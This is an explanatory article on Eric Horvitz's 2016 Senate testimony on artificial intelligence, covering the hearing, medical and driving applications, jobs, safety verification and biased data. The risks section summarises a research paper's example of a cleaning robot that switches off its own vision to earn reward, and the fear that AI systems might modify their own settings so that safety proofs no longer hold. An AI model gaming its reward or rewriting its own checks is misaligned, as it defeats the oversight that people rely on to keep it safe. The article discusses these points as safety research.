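# Eric Horvitz's 2016 Senate Testimony on Artificial Intelligence

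## The hearing, the witnesses and Horvitz's role

On 30 November 2016 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, then director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before a United States Senate subcommittee at a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". In his fifteen-page written statement for the hearing, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Horvitz described what he thought AI could do for hospitals, roads and schools, discussed the risks he saw, and ended with requests to government. The evidence for what he wrote and for what he said at the hearing is of uneven quality, as explained below.

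### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness had permission to meet at 2:30 p.m. in Room 253 of the Russell Senate Office Building, according to the Congressional Record's *Authority for Committees to Meet* (2016). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired it, and Gary Peters of Michigan was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, then the Democrats. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Space, Science, and Competitiveness* page lists six Republicans and five Democrats, with responsibilities covering science and technology research, technical standards and civil space policy. The subcommittee also oversaw NASA, the National Science Foundation and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which probably explains why a hearing on AI included a NASA scientist and returned so often to research funding.

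The White House office had published its own report on AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October 2016. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), the report made 23 policy recommendations and had a companion plan with priorities for federally funded AI research. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) presents the hearing as a follow-up to that report. The timing was awkward because Donald Trump had won the presidential election on 8 November and the administration that wrote the recommendations had less than two months left in office.

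### Was it the first?

Cruz told the room that this was "the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence". His office's press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, which includes his remarks, more carefully described it as the first "focused solely on artificial intelligence". Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, said the hearing was "billed as" the first in Congress, while The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) claimed only that it was the first in the Senate.

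The staff's wording is safer because the Joint Economic Committee, made up of senators and House members, had held a hearing six months earlier, on 25 May 2016, printed as *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016). One witness, Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told members about AI, deep learning and machine learning systems that could beat people at games people had invented. He expected such technology to put further pressure on middle-class jobs. Peters attended and spoke about driverless cars. Cruz also belonged to the committee, but he is not listed among the senators present.

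Still, AI was only one of several topics at that afternoon's hearing. The chairman opened with a 3D-printed gavel, and most of the discussion concerned wages, factory employment and the safety net. The hearing therefore doesn't contradict the "focused solely" claim, but it makes Cruz's broader sentence look imprecise. Settling the matter would require searching committee records back to the 1950s, when the field got its name, and neither Cruz nor his office cited such a search.

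### The witnesses

The committee announced five witnesses, noting that the list might change, and four testified. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2016) lists Horvitz, Andrew Moore, Greg Brockman and Steve Chien. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, published that day, lists the same four.

Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, was absent, although Cruz's office still listed him among the five invited witnesses in its release on the day of the hearing. No account of the hearing gives a reason for his absence. It left the panel without anyone from a medical institution, which is a pity, since Horvitz gave more space to medicine than to any other application.

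According to Engadget, Horvitz spoke first, followed by Moore, Brockman and Chien. Moore was dean of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Moore (2016) said in his statement that he had also been a Google vice president responsible for machine learning. Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he called the hearing an "important first opportunity" for senators to understand AI's effects. Chien led the artificial intelligence group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on spacecraft that make some of their own decisions. All four wanted more public money for AI research, but for different purposes.

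### Horvitz, and whom he spoke for

Horvitz's statement cites his own papers and talks in at least fourteen footnotes. Much of the cited work concerns how people and computers share a task. A 1999 paper set out principles for software in which the person and the program take the initiative in turn, and a 2003 paper dealt with when a computer should interrupt somebody and how disruptive the interruption would be. He had also helped build models that predict which heart-failure patients will soon return to hospital and which patients will catch an infection there. In 2015 he and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had published an article on the growing public worry about AI.

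Horvitz had also taken part in the White House process. In June 2016 he gave talks at two meetings that the Office of Science and Technology Policy held with outside partners, one on AI for social good and the other on safety and control. Microsoft made him its chief scientific officer in 2020.

The Senate Commerce Committee listed Horvitz first among the witnesses in its announcement. It gave his title as interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had founded that year to develop good practice, before his post at Microsoft. In the opening paragraph of his testimony, Horvitz mentioned the Partnership and then told the senators, "I am speaking today in my role at Microsoft." The Congressional Record lists him only under Microsoft.

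As a co-chair of the Partnership, Horvitz might have spoken with the backing of several competing companies, but he did not claim to. The "we" in his "we recommend" is most naturally read as Microsoft, which sold AI services and had an interest in how government would treat them. Some of his examples are Microsoft products, such as the speech translation in Skype, although he also cited Google's software for building AI models and Tesla's driver assistance. Most of the statement still reads like a researcher's survey of his field, with references to papers from universities and hospitals. Microsoft's interest is more likely to show in his recommendations than in his account of the science.

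### Cruz's opening

Cruz began by placing AI in a line of disruptions that included the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line, aviation and the internet. He said many people believed that AI might do more than any other single technology to shape the next fifty years. The applications he mentioned were earlier diagnosis of disease, traffic management, self-driving cars and voice assistants. He also cited a 2016 report from the consultancy Accenture, which predicted that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise labour productivity by as much as 40 percent, and a forecast from the market research firm Forrester that investment in AI would grow by more than 300 percent in a single year.

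Those are forecasts from firms that advise businesses on new technology, and Cruz did not explain how the firms had reached them. Engadget also dropped a qualifier, reporting Cruz's "up to 40 percent" as a boost of 40 percent.

Cruz also told the hearing that the United States was the "preeminent leader" in AI but that this could soon change. Ceding the lead to "China, Russia and other foreign governments", he said, would put the country at a technological disadvantage and perhaps threaten national security. He cited a *Wall Street Journal* passage about Chinese internet companies competing head-to-head with American ones, but offered no evidence about Russia. The Hill's daily technology newsletter, *Overnight Tech*, led its item on the hearing with this theme. CRA reported that other members of the subcommittee echoed it and that the witnesses agreed the country must not give up its lead.

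Cruz raised privacy and told his colleagues that Congress would have to think about it. Peters approached AI through his home state's auto industry. He had co-founded a Senate caucus on smart transportation, and he talked about the roughly 35,000 people who die on American roads each year, 94 percent of them because of human error, according to Engadget. Engadget's reporter was pleasantly surprised that senators from both parties took the witnesses seriously.

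### What survives of the day

The written statements are the best evidence of what the witnesses thought, since the witnesses chose the words themselves. Cruz's office published the full text of his opening statement and linked to a video. The authoritative source for the questions and answers is the printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017), issued by the Government Publishing Office.

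The reports that journalists and CRA published at the time are less reliable than this, and they differ in small details. On Moore's plan for training more AI specialists, CRA quoted him as wanting to train a million high-school students, while Engadget reported a million middle-school students. Route Fifty reported that he recommended starting science and mathematics education in elementary school. He may well have mentioned all three at different moments. The Hill quoted him warning that bad actors could "set up homemade rooms in a bad way", but he almost certainly said "drones", not "rooms".

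Cruz asked the panel when Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, would go online. This led to Horvitz's best-known exchange, but the account of it has the same weakness, since Route Fifty only paraphrased his answer. CRA's report is the fullest of the group, but CRA had an interest in the hearing. Moore sat on its government affairs committee, and Horvitz had served on the council of one of its offshoots. The report also singles out federal spending on basic research as the hearing's main recommendation, a cause in which CRA's members have a stake.

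### What Horvitz meant by AI

Horvitz offered two definitions of AI. The longer one covers both science and engineering: AI is a group of computer science disciplines that try to understand the mechanisms behind thought and intelligent behaviour, and that build those principles into useful machines. The shorter one comes from the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which marks the start of the field. The proposal's goal was for machines "to solve the kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Horvitz also quoted the proposal's view that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer, and remarked dryly that progress had been slower.

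The 1955 definition includes the word "now," so what it counts as AI changes over time. Once machines do a job routinely, people stop thinking of it as a job for humans and often stop calling it AI. Several of Horvitz's examples fit this pattern. Navigation systems plan routes with a method that dates back to a 1968 paper. In the 1990s, the Postal Service adopted software that reads handwritten addresses. Later versions of the machines that use it sort more than 25 billion letters a year, at an estimated saving of hundreds of millions of dollars.

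Horvitz used these cases to argue that AI advances through a steady flow of smaller innovations, even though public victories, such as the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997, make it seem to advance in leaps. Cruz had the statement available to him, but in his opening he named Deep Blue and the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* among the breakthroughs that had turned AI "from mere concept to reality".

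### The "inflection"

Both men nevertheless spoke of an inflection point. For Horvitz, this meant that people had begun developing and using AI applications faster over the previous decade. He could therefore hold both that the research had moved steadily and that its products had suddenly begun to arrive. He attributed the change to the enormous quantities of data produced as commerce, science, communication and entertainment moved onto the web, along with cheap data storage and retrieval, far more powerful computers, and better methods for learning from data.

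Those methods are called machine learning. Suppose a computer has to read the digits in a postal code. Nobody can write rules for every way people draw a seven, so engineers collect many images, each labeled with the correct digit, and run them through a program with many adjustable settings. The training procedure compares the program's guess for each image with the label and adjusts the settings to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the program can read digits in new images.

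The settings in a neural network are the strengths of the connections between simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results, and passes a signal to the next layer. A deep neural network has many layers. In a network that processes images, the early layers typically pick out edges and strokes, and the later ones combine these into whole shapes.

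Horvitz's best support for his account of the inflection is in a footnote. He wrote there that neural networks descend from learning procedures of the 1950s and that deep networks were themselves decades old. About seven years before the hearing, researchers trained deep networks on enough data and got surprisingly accurate results. If an old method starts working when data becomes plentiful, then a lack of data was a large part of what had held it back. By 2016 such networks were improving speech recognition, the recognition of faces and objects, and the processing of ordinary language. Horvitz gave no figures for the acceleration, so the senators had to rely on his judgement and his examples to gauge its size.

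Horvitz also credited thirty years of work on reasoning under uncertainty, which was not among the causes Cruz listed (processing power, big data, cloud computing, mobile devices and better algorithms). This work draws on statistics and decision science and lets a system act sensibly when its information is incomplete. Horvitz's own research belongs to this tradition, so he may have been inclined to rate it highly, but the credit fits the applications he had in mind.

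Nearly all of those were narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. General AI, a system able to do many different tasks, came up mostly in the questions, and The Register reported that Horvitz thought there was a lot of hype about it. He wanted senators to notice a more modest tool, the predictive model, which estimates how likely an outcome is. A hospital can train one on its past records, use it to estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within a month of discharge, and give extra help to those most likely to return.

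## The benefits Horvitz claimed for AI, and its effect on jobs

Most of the benefits Horvitz described come from using data to make predictions and then using the predictions to make decisions, as when a hospital predicts readmissions and chooses whom to help. He thought the same approach could help people run roads, schools and the power grid. A utility, for instance, could forecast demand for electricity and plan its distribution accordingly. The decision matters as much as the prediction, because a correct warning is worthless if nobody can act on it, or if acting costs more than the harm it would prevent.

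### Deciding which patients to help

Horvitz's clearest example was hospital readmission among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. He said that about 20 percent of Medicare patients who were in hospital in 2004 were readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and 35 percent within 90 days. These readmissions cost the country an estimated $17.4 billion that year. *A machine learning model to predict heart failure readmission* explains that hospitals have also had a financial reason to reduce readmissions since October 2012, when Medicare began adjusting payments based on readmission rates for heart failure and several other conditions.

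Follow-up calls, home visits and early clinic appointments can keep some patients from being readmitted, but a hospital that offers them to everyone may spend more than it saves. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* (Bayati, Braverman and colleagues, 2014), on which Horvitz was the last author, used the records of Medicare patients treated for heart failure at a large Washington-area hospital between 2007 and 2010. The researchers built a predictive model from 793 hospital visits and tested it on 379 later ones.

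They turned each visit into 3,388 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient had been admitted in the past six months or had a normal result on a particular blood test. Their method, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a patient and converts the total into a probability. With four times as many facts as visits, the model could easily learn quirks of the patients it was trained on that wouldn't recur in new ones. The researchers therefore used LASSO, which penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. The final model kept 253 facts.

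The model's accuracy was modest. Given one patient who returned within 30 days and one who did not, it ranked the first as riskier 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and 59 percent for LACE, a simple score that staff can work out by hand. According to *Readmission Risk Trajectories for Patients With Heart Failure*, earlier models for such patients ranged from 55 to 76 percent on the same measure, so 66 percent was ordinary. Missing data was part of the problem. Almost half of the readmissions in the test group were to other hospitals, and when the researchers left those patients out, the model's figure rose to 71 percent.

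The model only estimates a patient's risk of readmission, so the hospital still has to decide whom to help. Suppose a patient's chance of returning is *p*, a readmission costs *R*, and a follow-up programme costs *C* and prevents a share *e* of readmissions. The hospital's expected cost is *p* × *R* without the programme and *C* + (1 − *e*) × *p* × *R* with it, so the programme saves money when *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *R*). A readmission cost $13,679 on average, so a $1,300 programme that prevents 35 percent of readmissions is worth offering to patients with a risk above roughly 27 percent.

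Bayati and colleagues estimated that applying this rule to the 379 test visits would have prevented 18.2 percent of readmissions and cut costs by 3.8 percent, or about $49,000. Enrolling everyone would have raised costs by 3.2 percent. Using LACE instead of the model in the same rule would have prevented 2.6 percent of readmissions, even though LACE was only somewhat less accurate.

The benefit depends heavily on the assumptions. If the programme cost $300, the hospital could enrol everyone and the predictions would add nothing. If it cost $1,300 but prevented only 25 percent of readmissions, the rule would prevent 5.2 percent of them instead of 18.2. Selecting patients can also save more money than enrolling everyone while preventing fewer readmissions. For an $800 programme that prevents 35 percent of readmissions, selection saved 13.2 percent instead of 11.5, but prevented 31.4 percent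 of readmissions instead of 35. A hospital could correct for this by adding a penalty for harm to the patient to *R*. The paper allows for that, but its published figures are based only on financial costs.

All of these results were calculated from old records. No patient got a home visit because of the model, and the researchers acknowledged that a randomized experiment would be a stricter test. Horvitz was careful about this in his testimony, writing that such methods "could be used" to direct programmes to patients. A decade after the paper, researchers were still planning studies of whether such predictions change what happens to patients. *Machine Learning Model for Readmission Prediction of Patients With Heart Failure* is a protocol for one such study.

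### Deaths from medical error

Horvitz wrote that hospital errors kill "nearly 1,000 citizens per day", and that AI systems could make a significant dent in these deaths by reminding staff of what they have missed and noticing departures from good practice. He expected such systems to save tens of thousands of patients a year.

Horvitz had two recent sources for his figure of "nearly 1,000" deaths a day from preventable error. A 2013 study put these deaths above 400,000 a year, or 1,096 a day, and a 2016 study put them above 250,000 a year, or 685 a day. His figure is between the two but closer to the higher one. He also cited an older Institute of Medicine estimate as nearly 100,000 deaths a year, which is the top of the institute's range. *The Ethics of Error in Medicine* gives that range as 44,000 to 98,000.

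The main criticism of such totals is that they count too many deaths as preventable. *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* distinguishes an adverse event, any unintended injury from medical care, from an error, in which staff choose a wrong plan or fail to carry out a right one. A patient who reacts badly to the correct drug, with no warning in the records, has suffered an adverse event, but no one has made an error. According to *The Ethics of Error in Medicine*, the early studies treated every adverse event as preventable, while later reviewers judged that 3 to 5 percent of deaths probably were. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) reports earlier estimates of 6 to 27 percent of hospital deaths and notes doubts about whether reviewers can judge preventability reliably.

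These percentages are hard to reconcile with Horvitz's sources. The federal government counted about 715,000 deaths in American hospitals in 2010. Of that total, 250,000 deaths from error would be 35 percent and 400,000 would be 56 percent, both well above the range that Kobewka and colleagues reported. If 3 to 5 percent is right, errors cause roughly 60 to 100 deaths a day, and saving tens of thousands of patients a year would mean preventing nearly all of those deaths.

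Horvitz's two sources differed by 150,000 deaths a year, which was a reason to give a range, though few senators would have expected a computer scientist to audit figures from medical journals. He also did not estimate what share of errors software could catch. Even 20,000 preventable deaths a year would justify building such systems, but the testimony gives no good basis for predicting how many lives they would save.

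### Automatic braking and driverless cars

Horvitz gave much firmer figures for road safety. He wrote that more than 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads and that another 300,000 to 400,000 suffered incapacitating injuries. He blamed distraction and poor control for many crashes, particularly those in which a car leaves the road or hits the vehicle in front. He cited a 2012 study by Kusano and Gabler, who estimated that warnings, assisted braking and automatic braking could reduce serious injuries from rear-end collisions by nearly 50 percent.

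There is now a large body of field data to compare with that forecast. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) comes from a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The analysts matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. To allow for differences in how much people drive, they compared each group of cars' rear-end crashes with crashes that automatic braking cannot affect.

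Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49.1 percent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3 percent for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8 percent for crashes with serious or fatal ones. The last figure measures the outcome closest to the one in the forecast, and its margin of error runs from 36.2 to 46.9 percent, so "nearly 50 percent" was a little high but a good prediction for 2012. The carmakers have an interest in the result, which may bias it upward. But the analysts didn't know whether drivers had left the system on, so the figures could also understate its benefit.

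The systems did less to prevent other crashes. According to PARTS, automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists prevented only 8.5 percent of the crashes that injured them. Systems that steer the car back into its lane prevented 4 to 5 percent of crashes where a single car left the road, and about 10 percent of those where the injuries were moderate or worse.

This may help explain why the national death toll was about the same in 2025 as in 2015. TRIP, a transportation research group, reports in *Addressing America’s Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) that 35,484 people died in 2015, 43,230 in the peak year of 2021, and 36,640 in 2025. The 2025 total was 3 percent higher than in 2015, although the rate per mile was 4 percent lower because Americans drove more. Pedestrians and cyclists made up 21 percent of the dead and motorcyclists another 16 percent, and braking systems that prevent rear-end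 crashes between cars do little for any of them. The toll might have been higher without automatic braking, but national totals can't show whether it would have been.

The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* overstates the results, since the text calls the 2025 rate the second-lowest on record. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, 2.5 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025.

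Horvitz also expected automated cars to make roads safer, and the evidence for this is now strong where such cars operate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, studied the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, in four cities. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the taxis had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin the taxis crashed slightly more often than people, on a small sample.

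Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. The company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but concedes that no perfect comparison exists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage data, and its results are consistent with Waymo's.

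Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's total is still less than one ten-thousandth of that. At the national average rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over Waymo's mileage, which is too few to measure an effect on deaths alone. K. D. Kusano, who co-wrote the 2012 braking forecast, later co-wrote several of Waymo's safety comparisons.

### Do people and AI work better together?

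Horvitz mostly wanted AI to complement people. He imagined software as a "safety net" for doctors, a robot assisting a surgeon, and systems that infer what a person is trying to do and compensate for their blind spots. He reported that pathologists working with image-recognition software detected the spread of cancer more accurately. The reasoning is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

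Emergency braking fits this idea well because a person drives and the car brakes after the driver lapses. Other road data fit it less well. PARTS found no significant reduction in crashes from systems that only warn drivers that they are leaving their lane, but it did find one from systems that can also steer. Waymo's cars have no human driver, which also avoids the difficulty of handing control back and forth.

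Controlled studies of people working with AI have also had mixed results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for Horvitz's view because it suggests that people and AI may complement each other less as the machines improve, unless people learn when to defer to them.

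How the work is divided between people and software seems to matter a great deal. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read the highest-risk ones. Results from 2025 showed that this approach found 29 percent more cancers than the usual two readers, with 44 percent less reading work. Horvitz had proposed something similar for heart failure, using predictions to direct scarce human attention to the people most likely to need it.

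AI's effect on programming has been harder to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up. In February 2026 METR said that AI was probably saving developers time by then, but that its follow-up study was hard to interpret because many developers did not want to do tasks without AI.

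### Learning without labels, and joining abilities

Two of the research directions Horvitz listed anticipated how AI would develop. Most machine learning in 2016 needed people to label the data, and one of his hopes was for systems that could learn without labels, as toddlers seem to. Large language models now do much of their learning this way. In the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly guesses the next word, or piece of a word, in an existing text. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and engineers can use trillions of words.

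People wrote most of the text that the models train on, and developers later use human examples and ratings to make the models helpful. Horvitz also hoped that understanding toddlers would lead to machines that learn more efficiently, but there has been less progress on this. A thirteen-year-old has probably heard fewer than 100 million words, a tiny fraction of the number a large model trains on.

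He also saw promise in what he called "integrative intelligence", which meant combining separate abilities such as vision and language. His examples were programs that caption images and an automated administrative assistant that combined speech recognition, vision and predictive models. Leading models now work with text, images and often sound, and can answer questions about a photograph or a chart. Much of this progress has come from training one large network on several kinds of data, rather than from engineers joining specialised parts as Horvitz pictured, although developers still connect models to separate tools.

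### Jobs and who gains

As AI improved, machines could also do more of the work people were paid for. Horvitz wrote that few people doubted AI would make production more efficient and create new wealth. He cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that "advanced digital capabilities", a broader category than AI, could add $2.2 trillion to the American economy by 2025. He was less sure who would receive the money. He thought AI would affect which jobs existed, where they were and what they paid, but he did not predict how many would disappear. He wanted researchers to monitor these effects.

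Riley, in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*, a report on the hearing for the news site Inverse, wrote that automation would replace at least five million American jobs by 2020. She named no source, but the number resembles a 2016 World Economic Forum estimate that covered fifteen economies, not just the United States. At the hearing, Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked the witnesses what to do "if a whole occupation is suddenly displaced", and mentioned truck drivers who might not want to retrain for computer work.

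To address AI's effect on jobs, Horvitz called for training and retraining workers, a need his statement describes as "urgent". He repeated the point at the hearing. He warned that a skills gap would widen the income gap and leave many people behind, particularly women, young people and those in rural and underserved communities. He cited more than five million unfilled jobs and a forecast of almost 20 percent growth in jobs for computer and information analysts by 2024. Moore also stressed the shortage of people with AI training.

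This answers only part of the question Horvitz had raised. Training can help a worker move to a better job, but if much of the new wealth goes to the owners of the software, better-trained workers won't necessarily share in it. Vacancies are also weak evidence of a skills shortage, because a healthy economy always has millions of them as people change jobs. And the truck drivers Nelson mentioned might have retrained for jobs that would not last.

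So far, AI's effects on employment seem concentrated among young workers. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, but they saw tentative signs that employers in exposed occupations were hiring fewer young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) had reported a stronger pattern in American payroll records. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, while older developers fared better. Higher interest rates and a correction after the technology industry's pandemic hiring may explain some of the drop. Still, Horvitz had described computing as the field short of workers, and many of these young developers had trained for the kind of job he recommended.

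## The risks he described: safety, robustness, bias and misuse

In his list of challenges, Horvitz put safety directly after jobs. He expected people to use AI more and more in driving, surgery, commercial aviation and military operations, including weapons, where a mistake can kill. His main point about these systems, made in a footnote, was that engineers test a system in a closed world of situations they thought to include, then release it into the open world, which contains situations they left out. Some of these are "unknown unknowns", circumstances missing from the system's model with nothing to alert the system to the gap.

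More testing helps less than one might expect, because the people who decide what a system should handle often also decide what to test, and they tend to overlook the same things in both.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the classification changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

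This is a mild example of the problem, since any engineer could have listed jaywalking. Nobody can name a true unknown unknown in advance, so it is very hard to say how many a system still has.

### The failures he named

At the 2016 hearing, CRA reported, Horvitz said that AI systems are harder to secure because they are often so modular. He worried about attacks on a single component but gave no example. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University gave one at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), where Horvitz and Moore testified again. An attacker who changes a few pixels in an image can make a detection system misidentify an object, and every component downstream may then work perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

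He was vaguer about a second danger, "actions that are not considered by the system". The paper he cited on unintended behaviour, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is more specific. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues had published it that July. In one example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase in its way. In another, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. The paper also discusses how a system behaves when its surroundings differ from its training data, a problem close to Horvitz's open world.

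The paper treated accidents as problems that researchers could study with ordinary experiments, as did Horvitz. He cited the paper only in a footnote, which a busy senator would probably have missed.

Horvitz gave one sentence to the fear, which he attributed to others, that smart systems might modify their own settings and machinery. It deserved a little more attention because it affects the remedies he went on to offer. If engineers prove that a program stays within certain limits and the program then rewrites itself, their proof covers only the original version. He did treat the fear as a subject for research, and he similarly answered Cruz's question about Skynet by saying that imagining bad outcomes helps to prevent them.

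### The remedies, and what a guarantee is worth

Verification means proving or checking that a system's behaviour stays within stated limits. Engineers might prove from the code that a car never accelerates while the brake is on. They can also run a monitor that checks each of the system's commands and blocks any that break the rule. Verification works best for rules that are easy to state precisely. "Never hit a pedestrian" is much harder to verify, because engineers must first define a pedestrian in terms of what the camera records.

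Horvitz also proposed extending control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep aircraft and factories stable. In this approach, a controller models its sensors' errors, learns about its surroundings while operating, and takes only actions whose estimated chance of breaking a safety rule is below a set limit. This guarantees safe operation up to "a specified tolerated probability of failure". He cited a 2016 paper on the method by Dorsa Sadigh and Ashish Kapoor.

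That probability can look smaller than it is. As an illustration, suppose each manoeuvre a car makes has a 0.1 percent chance of failure, and that the failures are independent of each other. The chance of completing 1,000 manoeuvres without a failure is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63 percent:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

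To bring this down to 1 percent, the engineers would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 manoeuvres. Real failures are also rarely independent. Low sun, for example, might blind the same camera at every junction on a road. The average would still be one failure per 1,000 manoeuvres, but more runs would have no failures and some would have many.

Horvitz said these guarantees hold only "given that assumptions and learnings about the world hold". Suppose, in the same illustration, that the assumptions are wrong in 1 percent of manoeuvres and nobody knows what the car does then. The engineers can now promise only that the failure rate will be at most about 1.1 percent, eleven times the original figure. The 1 percent is itself a guess about the open world, so the mathematics does not remove the problem in his footnote.

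Failsafe design handles unexpected failures better because it doesn't require engineers to foresee their cause. A lift's emergency brake grips the rails when the lift falls too fast, whatever made it fall. But the method needs a safe state, and a car in the fast lane or an aircraft in flight can't simply stop. It also needs a trigger. The Uber software could not reliably identify what it had detected, but that uncertainty did not trigger early braking.

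Horvitz hoped to address this last difficulty with models that allow for their own gaps. A system might detect that its predictions keep turning out wrong, or that a scene is unlike anything in its training data, and slow down or ask for help. He called this "an interesting AI research challenge" and did not claim that anyone had solved it. He also thought the field might need agreed practices for testing new systems, structuring trials and reporting the results.

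### Handing control between person and machine

When a system requests help, the person may not be ready to give it. Horvitz wanted systems that track people's attention and intentions, explain their own inferences, and make sure people understand the situation, especially when control passes between person and machine.

In Tempe, the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the car sounded its first warning about a fifth of a second before the impact. The safety board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency, which is predictable in this job because people who watch a machine do well for hours stop watching closely. Making the machine more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less attentive. Better signals of the kind Horvitz described would help, but not if the software gives them too late for the driver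 to react.

### Systems whose values match people's

A system can work as designed and still make choices that people reject. Horvitz gave the example of a car whose manoeuvres shift the risk of injury between its passengers and pedestrians. He wrote that as systems gain autonomy, the values guiding their decisions must be "aligned with the values of people and with greater society".

Suppose swerving gives a passenger a 2 percent chance of injury, while braking in a straight line gives a pedestrian a 1.5 percent chance of the same injury. A car that counts the two people equally will brake. If its designers give the pedestrian's injury one and a half times the weight of the passenger's, perhaps because the passenger chose to get into the car, the weighted risk of braking becomes 2.25, compared with 2 for swerving, and the car will swerve. Any rule the designers choose implies some weighting,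 even if they never discuss it.

Horvitz said that researchers were working on how to represent such values, learn them from people and make them visible. He did not say whose values should prevail when people disagree. A carmaker's customers and pedestrians may well want these values weighted differently, and no method of learning values from data will determine which group to learn from.

### How data become biased

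Horvitz's example of biased data came from criminal justice, where judges had used predictive models to help decide which defendants to release before trial. He thought these models could improve lives and save money, but that they needed "great caution". Bias can come from how people collect data, from outdated data, or from using a system on people who differ from those in its training data.

Uneven data collection can bias a model. Suppose courts in two districts release 1,000 defendants each, and 200 in each district go on to commit an offence. If police catch half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, the records will contain 100 offences from the first and 50 from the second. A model that learns from these records will rate defendants from the first district as twice as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate.

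Bail records also omit how detained people would have behaved if judges had released them. If a model gives members of some group high risk scores and judges detain them, the records will never contain the evidence that could correct those scores. Data can also become outdated quickly. If a court starts sending text-message reminders, far fewer people may miss their hearings, but a model built on older records will keep predicting the old rate.

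In May 2016, before Horvitz testified, the news organisation ProPublica examined racial bias in COMPAS, a risk score used by courts in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled about 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Researchers soon proved that when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, no imperfect score can in general be fair in both senses. Horvitz's call to study how models perform for "different constituencies" is sensible, but someone still has to choose between the two kinds of fairness.

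### Opaque systems and unsettled liability

At the hearing, Horvitz said that high-stakes applications should not have "cultural biases", according to The Register. CRA reported that he also called for more transparency in how AI systems reason, because users will want to know why a system recommends something before they trust it. In his statement, he added that transparency "may be especially important in applications in governance".

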